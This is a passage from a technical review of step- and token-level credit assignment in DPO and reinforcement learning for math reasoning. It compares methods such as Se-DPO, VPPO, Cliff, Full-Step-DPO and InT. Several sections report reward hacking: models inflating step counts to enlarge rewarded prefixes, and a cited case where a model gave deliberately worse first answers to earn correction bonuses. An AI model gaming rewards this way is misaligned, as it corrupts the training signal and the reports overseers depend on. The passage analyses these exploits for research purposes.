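cDPO fixes all its weights before DPO begins. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, argue that such weights go out of date, so their method computes them during training from two signals. The first is the size of the token's reward in DPO, $|\beta a_t|$, which shows how far training has moved that token's probability from the reference model's. The second is the reference model's uncertainty at that position, because rewards are noisier where many tokens are plausible. A small network turns the two signals into a weight for each token, and the weights in each response average 1. The network learns from the preference loss, without error labels.

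The weights changed a great deal during training. Only 33.6 percent of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, when chance alone would give 20 percent. To test whether the changes matter, Zhao and colleagues computed the weights once, after the first 4 percent of training, and then froze them. For Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 23.2 percent with DPO, 23.8 percent with frozen weights and 28.8 percent with changing ones. This comparison puts fixed weights at a disadvantage, because they were frozen when they were least reliable. Using fixed weights from a finished run would be a fairer test.

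The method is also partly circular, because it gives more weight to tokens that training has already moved. How far a token moves depends on the model's confidence in it. Suppose a small DPO update on rejected A changed only the logits at each position. In relative units, the log-probability of the false 26 would fall by 1.4, that of "Let's" by 0.95 and that of the correct 36 by 0.02. But the log-probability of a correct token with a probability of 0.3 would fall by about 1.0. The size of the reward therefore separates surprising tokens from expected ones better than it separates wrong tokens from right ones. It may improve over many pairs, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' test with planted errors suggested.

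The benchmark results are mixed. On pairs labelled by one of the two reward models, Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8 percent with DPO to 50.6 percent. But its score on MT-Bench, which rates answers on an absolute scale, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

### Rewarding the good prefix

None of these methods checks whether a step is correct. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model to do this and find the first incorrect step. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), applies reinforcement learning to single responses, not preference pairs.

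They first measured how much of a failed response is correct before its first error. In 3,000 failed responses from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, 88 percent had at least one correct step before the first error. This correct prefix made up 34 percent of the steps on average. These figures depend on the process reward model's judgments of where the first error occurs. When the team compared 300 of these judgments with those of OpenAI's o1, the reward model had placed the error earlier than o1 did in 25 percent of cases and later in 9 percent, so the true prefixes may be longer.

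A second experiment tested whether the prefixes are useful. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the good prefix of a failed attempt. The comparison is uneven because each prefix got 32 continuations and a problem could have up to 32 prefixes, which gave the second method as many as 1,024 attempts per problem.

VPPO works as follows:

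1. The prompt asks the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.
2. In each failed response, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores every step. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.
3. Every token of a correct response gets a credit of 1. Tokens in the good prefix of a failed response get $\alpha$, which is 0.5, and the remaining tokens get 0.
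4. The program averages the credit over each response and then over the group, and subtracts that average from every token's credit.

Because of the last step, VPPO doesn't always reward a good prefix. The table shows the resulting updates for groups of eight responses of equal length, assuming that the rewarded prefix makes up 34 percent of each failed response. Tokens with positive numbers become more likely. The GRPO columns leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which VPPO also leaves out.

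| Tokens | GRPO, 2 of 8 correct | VPPO, 2 of 8 correct | GRPO, 6 of 8 correct | VPPO, 6 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | +0.75 | +0.62 | +0.25 | +0.21 |
| Good prefix | −0.25 | +0.12 | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| First error onwards | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.75 | −0.79 |

Once the model succeeds on more than about 40 percent of its attempts, the good prefix gets a penalty, though a smaller one than the rest of the response. Liu, Yu and colleagues set such penalties to zero for one of their three models, which had already been through instruction training.

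VPPO differs most from GRPO when every attempt fails. GRPO then provides no training signal because all the responses have the same reward, while VPPO still makes the good prefixes more likely and what follows them less likely. For a simplified problem with $H$ steps, two choices at each step and only one correct path, the paper proves that learning from final answers alone takes on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding the correct prefix takes about $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the detector is always right.

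| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

The scores are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. VPPO's lead shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.5 points against the middle column, which is the fairer baseline. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the lead comes from a single competition set. Still, the location of the error seems to be the useful part of the signal. Two methods that used the same kind of information to give each response a single score, based on the average step score or the share of correct steps, reached only 31.8 and 32.4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, below GRPO.

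### Gaining reward by adding steps

The first version of VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, and the model learned to write more steps. The program finds steps by looking for the word "Step" and a number. A mistake inside a long step makes the whole step count as wrong, but if the model splits the same text into many short steps, the steps before the mistake join the rewarded prefix. One solution to a problem about inverse functions had 26 steps, many of them a single line.

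The remedy is to withhold the reward from the last part of the good prefix, where the extra steps would collect. Withholding it from as many tokens as the prompt contains worked best, raising the average for Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4 to 35.4 and keeping the number of steps stable. A fixed cut of 200 tokens gave 34.9, and a cut of 10 percent of the response gave 34.5. Liu, Yu and colleagues offer no theoretical reason why prompt length should work best. The amount of reward also matters. Accuracy was steady for $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 but fell to 33.0, below GRPO, at 0.9.

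### Checking against a reference solution

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the process reward model with a general language model as judge. The judge first solves the problem. If a program confirms the judge's answer, the judge compares each of the student model's responses with that solution and marks the first mistake. It is instructed to ignore harmless typos and valid alternative methods. If the judge's answer is wrong, training on that problem uses ordinary GRPO instead.

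Tokens from the mistake onwards get GRPO's usual penalty. The good prefix gets $\lambda$ times the reward of a correct response, and then the program shifts all the values so that they average zero. The best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which gives the prefix no reward and makes its update slightly negative after the shift. For example, if two of eight equal-length responses are correct and the good prefix makes up 34 percent of each failed response, the update is −0.15 for the prefix and −0.72 for the rest of the failed response.

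Han and colleagues ran a control to separate the effect of locating the error from the effect of using a judge. In the control, the judge only decided whether each response was correct, and GRPO applied that verdict to every token.

| Student and task | GRPO | GRPO with the judge's verdict | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 24.2 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
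| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 49.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, code | 21.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

The judge here was an unnamed leading model. Finding the first mistake helped in three of the four cases, most for Qwen3-4B in mathematics. In the fourth case, the judge's verdict alone produced the whole gain.

Responses again grew longer when training rewarded the prefix. At $\lambda = 1$, the average length in mathematics rose from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens, while accuracy fell from 65.7 to 64.0 percent. Correct but unnecessary text before the mistake earns credit, so the model can gain by delaying the hard part of the problem.

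### What a wrong location costs

If a detector marks the error in rejected A too early, at 3 × 12 = 36, the correct multiplication gets the penalty meant for the mistake. If it marks the error too late, at 26 / 2 = 13, the false subtraction counts as part of the good prefix. In the group with two correct responses, VPPO would then make the false subtraction more likely (+0.12) instead of less likely (−0.38).

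Liu, Yu and colleagues call early detections benign because they never reward a false step. That is true, but correct steps after the marked point still get the full penalty. An early mark moves the method back towards GRPO, which penalizes the whole failed response anyway. A late mark is worse because it can reward the mistake. This is one reason to cut the end off the rewarded prefix, which protects against slightly late detections.

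A developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing the threshold. The figures below are for the process reward model on 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, a dataset with the first error marked.

| Threshold | Exact step | Too early | Too late | No error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.8 | 63.2% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 58.5% | 34.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

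Han and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators on 50 failed solutions. They measured distance in sentences, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above.

| Judge | Within one sentence, correct reference | Average distance, correct reference | Within one sentence, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 80% | 1.2 sentences | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 3.3 sentences | 42% |
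| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 3.8 sentences | 44% |

With 50 solutions, each percentage has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The distances also don't show whether the judges placed the error too early or too late, which determines the harm. Even the best judge was more than a sentence away in a fifth of the cases, which may partly reflect honest disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong.

Unreliable judging can remove the benefit. When the team stopped checking the judge's own solutions, the leading model's results hardly changed, but Phi-4-mini's mathematics score with Gemma as the judge fell from 50.9 to 48.3, below the 49.8 of plain GRPO. Some of that drop probably comes from wrong judgments of whole responses, because without the check the judge also labels answers as correct or incorrect.

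### Applying the rule to a preference pair

VPPO's rule translates easily into a loss on an ordinary pair. Let $k$ be the divergence point and $e$ the first token of the first false step, or $k$ itself if that step begins in the shared prefix, as in C. Then

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t\ge k} a_t^w \;-\; \rho\sum_{k\le t<e} a_t^l \;-\; \sum_{t\ge e} a_t^l\right)$$

With $\rho = 1$ this is plain DPO. With $\rho = 0$, training neither penalizes nor rewards the good prefix of the rejected response, and a negative $\rho$ rewards it. VPPO's arithmetic gives a $\rho$ close to zero. In a group of one correct and one failed response, with the same 34 percent prefix, the penalty on the good prefix is about 15 percent of the penalty on the rest of the failed response.

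For rejected A, setting $\rho$ to zero would remove the penalty from "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36." and keep it on everything from 36 − 8 = 26 onwards. The push on the logit of "Let's" would fall only from 1 to 0.5, because the loss still raises the probability of "First" at the same position. To remove the rest, the developer would also have to drop the opening word from the chosen side.

A late mark does less damage here than in VPPO. If $\rho$ is zero, the loss neither penalizes nor rewards the mistake, so the model learns little about the error from that pair. Inflating the number of steps would also be less of a risk with a fixed dataset, because the model can't gain anything by changing how it writes. The risk would return if the developer kept sampling new pairs from the trained model.

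Neither Liu, Yu and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested such a loss on preference pairs, so its benefit there is still a conjecture. Step-DPO is the closest test, but the two responses in each of its new pairs share the good prefix, so the prefix needs no protection. A convincing test on ordinary pairs would include a run that spreads the same total penalty evenly over the rejected response, to show whether any gain comes from where the penalty is applied or just from a weaker penalty.

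## What should be done with correct steps after the error?

A loss that spares the good prefix and penalizes everything from the first false step on still lowers some correct text. Text after an error can be correct in three ways:

- It can build on the error, as 26 / 2 = 13 does in rejected A.
- It can be independent of the error. A response that has just written 36 − 8 = 26 might add that the 8 missing pencils would have made 4 pairs, which is true whatever the subtraction gives.
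- It can correct the error, as rejected D does with "No, 36 − 8 = 28."

### What a penalty on later steps changes

A penalty on 26 / 2 = 13 can spread to correct solutions through the interference described earlier, because the model uses the same parameters to divide 26 by 2 in A and 28 by 2 in the chosen response. If the model stored separate probabilities for every context, the penalty would be harmless, since it would affect only a line that the model never reaches once it stops writing 36 − 8 = 26.

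How far it spreads depends partly on the push on each token's logit, which is $1-p$ for a token with probability $p$. The probabilities below follow from the invented success probabilities for the pencil problem, assuming the imaginary model divides 26 as reliably as 28 and never recovers from a failed correction.

| Token | Role | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "26" after 36 − 8 | the slip in A and D | 0.17 | 0.83 |
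| "26" opening A's next step | carries the slip forward | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "13" in A | valid division | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| "No" in D | begins the correction | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "28" in D's correction | completes it | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Final "12" in D | new error | at most 0.07 | at least 0.93 |

Plain DPO barely changes the probability of the valid division, because the model already assigns it a high probability. It pushes "No" down almost as much as the slip, because this model rarely corrects itself. So in a pair like D, plain DPO heavily penalizes the correction, which is the part of the later text most worth keeping.

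The "26" that opens A's next step accurately copies the previous line, but the model could still have written "No" there instead. Penalizing the "26" moves probability towards that correction.

Over many pairs this second effect is larger, as an original calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one model writes all the responses, and a developer pairs correct ones with wrong ones at random. The average update to the logit of "No" after the slip then has three parts, in units proportional to how often the slip occurs. Corrected responses that succeed raise the logit by 0.17, and corrected responses that fail, like D, lower it by 0.13. Responses that carry the 26 forward, like A, raise it by 0.53, because penalizing "26" makes "No" more likely. The total is +0.57. A loss that ignored everything after the first false step in the rejected response would keep only the 0.17, less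 than a third of the total. Penalizing the text after an error can therefore help a model learn to correct itself, even though it does the opposite in some pairs.

### Is a step after an error right or wrong?

For Jia and colleagues the question has no good answer, which is why they label partial responses and count every one from the first error on as wrong. This principle lets them train a process reward model from final answers alone, without step labels:

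1. The model predicts, for each partial response, the probability $p_t$ that it contains an error.
2. A weighted average combines the predictions into one for the whole response, $\hat p = \sum_t w_t p_t$, with $w_t = e^{p_t/\alpha} / \sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}$. High predictions get more weight, because one error is enough to make a response wrong.
3. Training moves $\hat p$ towards 1 if the final answer is wrong and towards 0 if it is right.

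Taking the highest $p_t$ would follow the principle more exactly, but when the team tried it, the model learned to raise its prediction only at the last step, where the outcome is already visible. With the weighted average, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best rival method that needs no human step labels. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 37.6, against 30.9. ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error, so these scores don't measure how well the method handles the steps after it.

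Responses that correct their own errors don't fit the principle. If D had ended with 28 / 2 = 14, its correct answer would have marked the response as error-free, although it contains an error. Jia and colleagues tested a similar kind of noise by replacing up to 20 percent of the correct responses with flawed ones still labeled "correct", and the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. They also propose deleting retracted steps and judging what remains, but they did not test this. In D, that would leave 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28 and 28 / 2 = 12, which correctly places the error in the last step.

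Several other teams avoid the question by cutting responses off at the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) labels steps only up to that error because the correctness of later ones is hard to define, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the same reason. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which also discards the later steps, describes the ambiguity most clearly: a step could be judged by whether it is valid locally or by what it contributes to the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues go further and want a reward model's scores to stay low on every step after a fatal error. In training, leaving later steps unlabelled suggests masking them, while labelling them wrong suggests penalising them.

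The ambiguity seems smaller than it appears in these papers. The step 26 / 2 = 13 is correct arithmetic but gives the wrong number of pairs. For a preference loss, it matters whether the model would do better if it wrote this text less often in this place, and that can differ between tokens of the same step. The model would do better if it wrote the "26" less often, since that token carries the earlier slip forward, but not the "13", which correctly completes the division.

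### Labelling later steps as well

Long solutions from reasoning models often contain errors that the model then repairs, so a cut at the first error throws away much of the text. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, label the rest with two rules:

- Error propagation: a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier mistakes and neither corrects them nor starts a new approach.
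- Error cessation: a step after a mistake is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

In A, 26 / 2 = 13 counts as incorrect under the propagation rule. In D, the slip is incorrect, 36 − 8 = 28 counts as correct under the cessation rule, and 28 / 2 = 12 is a new error. Neither rule covers the remark that 8 pencils make 4 pairs, because it doesn't build on the slip or replace it.

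The team first tested whether three existing process reward models handle corrections, using solutions with correct final answers. Some solutions had no errors, and others had errors that were later repaired. The best model classified 98 percent of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88 percent of the repaired ones. Another model classified 79 percent of the error-free solutions and 27 percent of the repaired ones as correct.

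To get training data, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long solutions in clearly separated steps, and had OpenAI's o1 apply the rules to each step. Human annotators accepted 96.3 percent of o1's judgments and 66.8 percent of GPT-4o's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the resulting 1.7 million labelled samples, then used the model to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem.

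| Reward model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | F1 on single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both rules | 81.6% | 26.7% | 0.828 |
| MathShepherd | 77.8% | 26.7% | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 77.6% | 16.7% | 0.768 |
| Skywork | 75.4% | 13.3% | 0.512 |

The F1 scores are biased towards the new model, because o1 also helped to label the test steps. The other columns don't have this bias, but they compare models with different training data. A separate experiment better isolates the effect of labels after the first error. The team cut each training solution at its first error, once with the same solutions and once with extra solutions to replace the lost labels. The scores below are averages of the results when picking from 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions.

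| Training labels | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 78.5% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 77.4% | 15.8% |
| Up to the first error, same number of labels | 78.6% | 15.0% |

With equal numbers of labels, the advantage disappears on MATH500. On AIME it amounts to one or two problems out of 30. So labeling steps after the error seems to help mainly by providing more labels per solution, and there is little evidence here that the reward model learns anything from them that it couldn't learn from labels before the error. The experiment also doesn't train a language model on the labels, which would be a more direct test for preference learning.

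Labels from rollouts have a related weakness, because a false step gets a good label if the model often repairs it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to look for such repairs and counts each rollout that contains one as a failure for the repaired step. In the pencil problem, 15 percent of the continuations from the slip succeed, all by correcting it, so this rule would reduce the estimate to zero.

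### Full-Step-DPO: a weight for every step

Where Step-DPO trains on a single step, Full-Step-DPO by Xu and colleagues keeps whole responses and gives every step a weight in the gradient:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_i w_i^w\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^w \mid x, s_{<i}^w) - \sum_i w_i^l\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(s_i^l \mid x, s_{<i}^l)\right]$$

$$w_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad w_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

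Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th step and $r_i$ is its score from a process reward model, between 0 and 1. A step with a higher score gets more reward in the chosen response and less penalty in the rejected one. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the scores matter. Xu and colleagues used 0.5, so the largest weight in a response is at most 1.65 times the smallest. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a correct step at 0.93 and the step that led to the mistake at 0.36. In a rejected response, the penalty on the step that led to the mistake would be only 1.33 times as strong as the penalty on the correct step.

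The scores also measure something other than correctness. To train the reward model, the team sampled 32 solutions per problem and gave every step in a solution the label of its final answer. A model trained this way estimates the success probability after each step. With the invented values from the pencil problem as scores, the penalty is distributed as follows:

| Step | Share of the penalty in A | Share of the penalty in D |
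|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 26% | 21% |
| 36 − 8 = 26 | 36% | 29% |
| 26 / 2 = 13 | 38% | |
| No, 36 − 8 = 28 | | 19% |
| 28 / 2 = 12 | | 31% |

This order is sensible in D, where the final error comes first and the correction last. In A, however, the valid division gets the largest share, because success is no longer possible by then. Xu and colleagues describe the method as similar to Step-DPO when $\gamma$ is very large, but in A a very large $\gamma$ would put the whole penalty on 26 / 2 = 13. Basing the weight on the drop in success probability, instead of its level, would avoid this.

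Accuracy improved for all four models that they trained:

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath Mistral 7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
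| | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

The lead over Step-DPO doesn't show that scoring every step is better than scoring one, because the amount, source and selection of the training data changed along with the loss. Both methods used the same problems, but the Step-DPO models were either trained on the public Step-DPO data or were public models already trained on it. For Full-Step-DPO, the team sampled new solutions, ranked them by average score, and made 16 pairs per problem from the top four correct and the bottom four wrong ones.

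The DPO column is also a poor baseline, since a fall from 88.3 to 27.3 percent suggests that training broke down. In their work on Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues reached 81.4 percent on GSM8K with plain DPO on the same MetaMath model, matching the Full-Step-DPO result. The most relevant test varied only $\gamma$, for MetaMath Mistral. An intermediate value did best, so the step weights seem to help somewhat. But $\gamma = 0$ isn't quite plain DPO, because it weights each step by one divided by the number of steps, which reduces the influence of long responses.

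### InT: replacing the false step

One can also throw away everything from the error on and write something better. *InT* by Yang, Bai and colleagues, whose measurements of critical errors appeared earlier, does this with supervised training instead of a preference loss:

1. The model writes a solution that fails.
2. The same model compares the solution with a reference solution, finds the first critical error, and writes a single step to replace it. The team discards replacements that reveal the final answer.
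3. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. If no continuation succeeds, the team drops the example. This left 1,076 of about 4,000 hard problems.
4. Supervised training raises the probability of the correct prefix and the replacement step.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, for 400 steps.

The training text in step 4 stops at the replacement, even though successful continuations are available. The team tested this choice on 235 problems by changing one part of the recipe at a time:

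| Training text | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and replacement | 202 | 7.7% |
| The same, without dropping failed replacements | 196 | 5.1% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.9% |
| Prefix, replacement and correct continuation | 111 | 2.3% |

Adding correct text after the repair was the most harmful change. Yang, Bai and colleagues think that copying one continuation limits what the model later explores. Length may also matter. A replacement is usually under 200 tokens and a full response averages nearly 7,000, so the repaired step is a very small part of the signal when the model trains on the whole response.

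The final results come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Two of the four benchmarks count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The averages here leave out the training problems, which the paper's own averages include.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| RL with hints from reference solutions | 16.9 | 29.9 |
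| Supervised training on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Supervised training on rewritten solutions, then RL | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 25.6 | 34.9 |

Plain reinforcement learning added 7 points, and InT added 3 more. The comparison with rewritten solutions is more informative, because in both cases the model had a reference solution and corrected its own work. A short repair at the right place scored 6 points higher than rewriting the whole answer. The team also found that rewritten solutions are less like the model's normal output, which may be part of the reason.

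For A, InT would train on "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28." The original step and its replacement would also make a Step-DPO pair. For D, InT doesn't count the corrected slip as the critical error, so the prefix would end with "No, 36 − 8 = 28." and the replacement would be 28 / 2 = 14. Supervised training on that text would raise the probability of the correction, but also of the slip before it.

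### Four treatments of A and D

A preference loss could penalize all steps after the first false one, mask them, weight them by score, or raise the probability of corrections while penalizing the rest. All four options still penalize the first false step.

| Treatment | Rejected A | Rejected D |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize all later steps | lowers 36 − 8 = 26 and 26 / 2 = 13 | lowers the slip, the correction and the final error |
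| Mask all later steps | lowers only 36 − 8 = 26 | lowers only the slip |
| Weight by step score, as in Full-Step-DPO | lowers every step, 26 / 2 = 13 the most | lowers every step, the final error the most and the correction the least |
| Reward corrections, penalize the rest | lowers 36 − 8 = 26 and 26 / 2 = 13 | lowers the slip and the final error, raises the correction |

Masking gives the cleanest result in A and the worst in D. In D, it penalizes only the repaired slip and misses the final error, 28 / 2 = 12, as would any rule based only on the first false step. The slip deserves some penalty, but the final error reduced the chance of success more, so missing it is the bigger fault. Starting the penalty at the decisive error would catch 28 / 2 = 12 but leave the slip unpenalized.

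Only the last treatment handles every step of D correctly, and it needs a judge that can follow an argument past its first mistake. The judge also has to tell whether a later step fixes the error or only claims to. The instructions in *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on agents that act over many steps, count an error as corrected only if a later step acts to fix it and the record confirms that the error or its effects are gone.

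Penalizing everything from the first false step on is probably good enough for short solutions without corrections, because the model assigns high probability to most of the valid steps that follow. Both that rule and the mask look like poor choices for long solutions with many corrections.

### Does rewarding corrections teach a model to make errors?

If a correction earns extra reward, a model could earn more by making a mistake and then fixing it. In the pencil problem, a small bonus would be enough. The imaginary model succeeds 93 percent of the time after writing 36 − 8 = 28 directly, and 75 percent of the time after writing 26 and then "No". Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a correction earns an extra $b$. If the bonus is given regardless of the answer, making the mistake first has the higher expected reward when $0.75 + b > 0.93$, or $b > 0.18$. If the bonus depends on a correct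 answer, the condition is $0.75(1+b) > 0.93$, which raises the threshold only to 0.24. Both thresholds approach zero as the model gets better at correcting itself.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which rewards for good behaviour kept rising while accuracy fell, and recommends giving those rewards only when the answer is correct. A model then can't earn them with wrong answers, but by the arithmetic above it still has an incentive to make errors on purpose. The reward in *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, has a further weakness. It adds 1 if the model writes "re-examine" and answers correctly, and subtracts 1 if it writes the word and answers wrongly. A model that is right more than half the time therefore gains on average by writing the word, even when there is nothing to correct.

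The best direct evidence comes from Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They use reinforcement learning on a three-part exchange in which a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, and then gives a final answer. The model gets extra reward for correcting a wrong first answer, and they report that in their own code it exploited this by giving worse first answers so that it had something to correct. They don't say how often this happened or how large the effect was.

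The models didn't learn to make deliberate mistakes in the main runs. Average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma 2 9B. The reward amounts probably explain this. Two correct answers and a correct verdict on the objection earn 2.4, and a deliberate mistake can never earn more. A wrong first answer earns as much only if the objection is also wrong and the model then finds the right answer unaided, which it did about 4 percent of the time.

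Abbasloo and Cheng also ran SCoRe, a 2024 self-correction recipe with a much stronger incentive. In its second stage, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 11, while two right answers earn 2. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. First-answer accuracy still rose, to 55.3 percent for Qwen and 32.9 percent for Gemma. The Gemma figure is about 4 points lower than with their own method, which is consistent with a mild form of the exploit. But SCoRe doesn't reward the first answer in the first half of training, which could also explain the gap.

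These results concern whole answers in reinforcement learning, not steps in preference pairs. With a fixed set of pairs, a model can't collect more bonuses by making more mistakes, but it can still learn to make mistakes by imitating chosen responses that slip and then correct themselves. DPO pushes up the probability of every token in a chosen response, and a false 26 with a probability of 0.17 would get a strong push. This does little harm when the model writes both sides of the pairs, because the slip is then more common in rejected responses than in chosen ones (about 13 times as common in the pencil problem). The protection is weaker when the chosen responses come from a reasoning model that often slips and recovers, and the rejected ones come from a different model that makes other mistakes.

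The risk is lower if training rewards the correction but not the error. *ScRPO* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning. It puts a failed solution in the prompt, asks the model to analyse the mistake and try again, and updates only the analysis tokens, based on whether the new answer is right. In a preference pair, a developer could do the same by leaving the slip in the context with a weight of zero and raising the probability of only "No, 36 − 8 = 28." There seems to be no published test of that loss.
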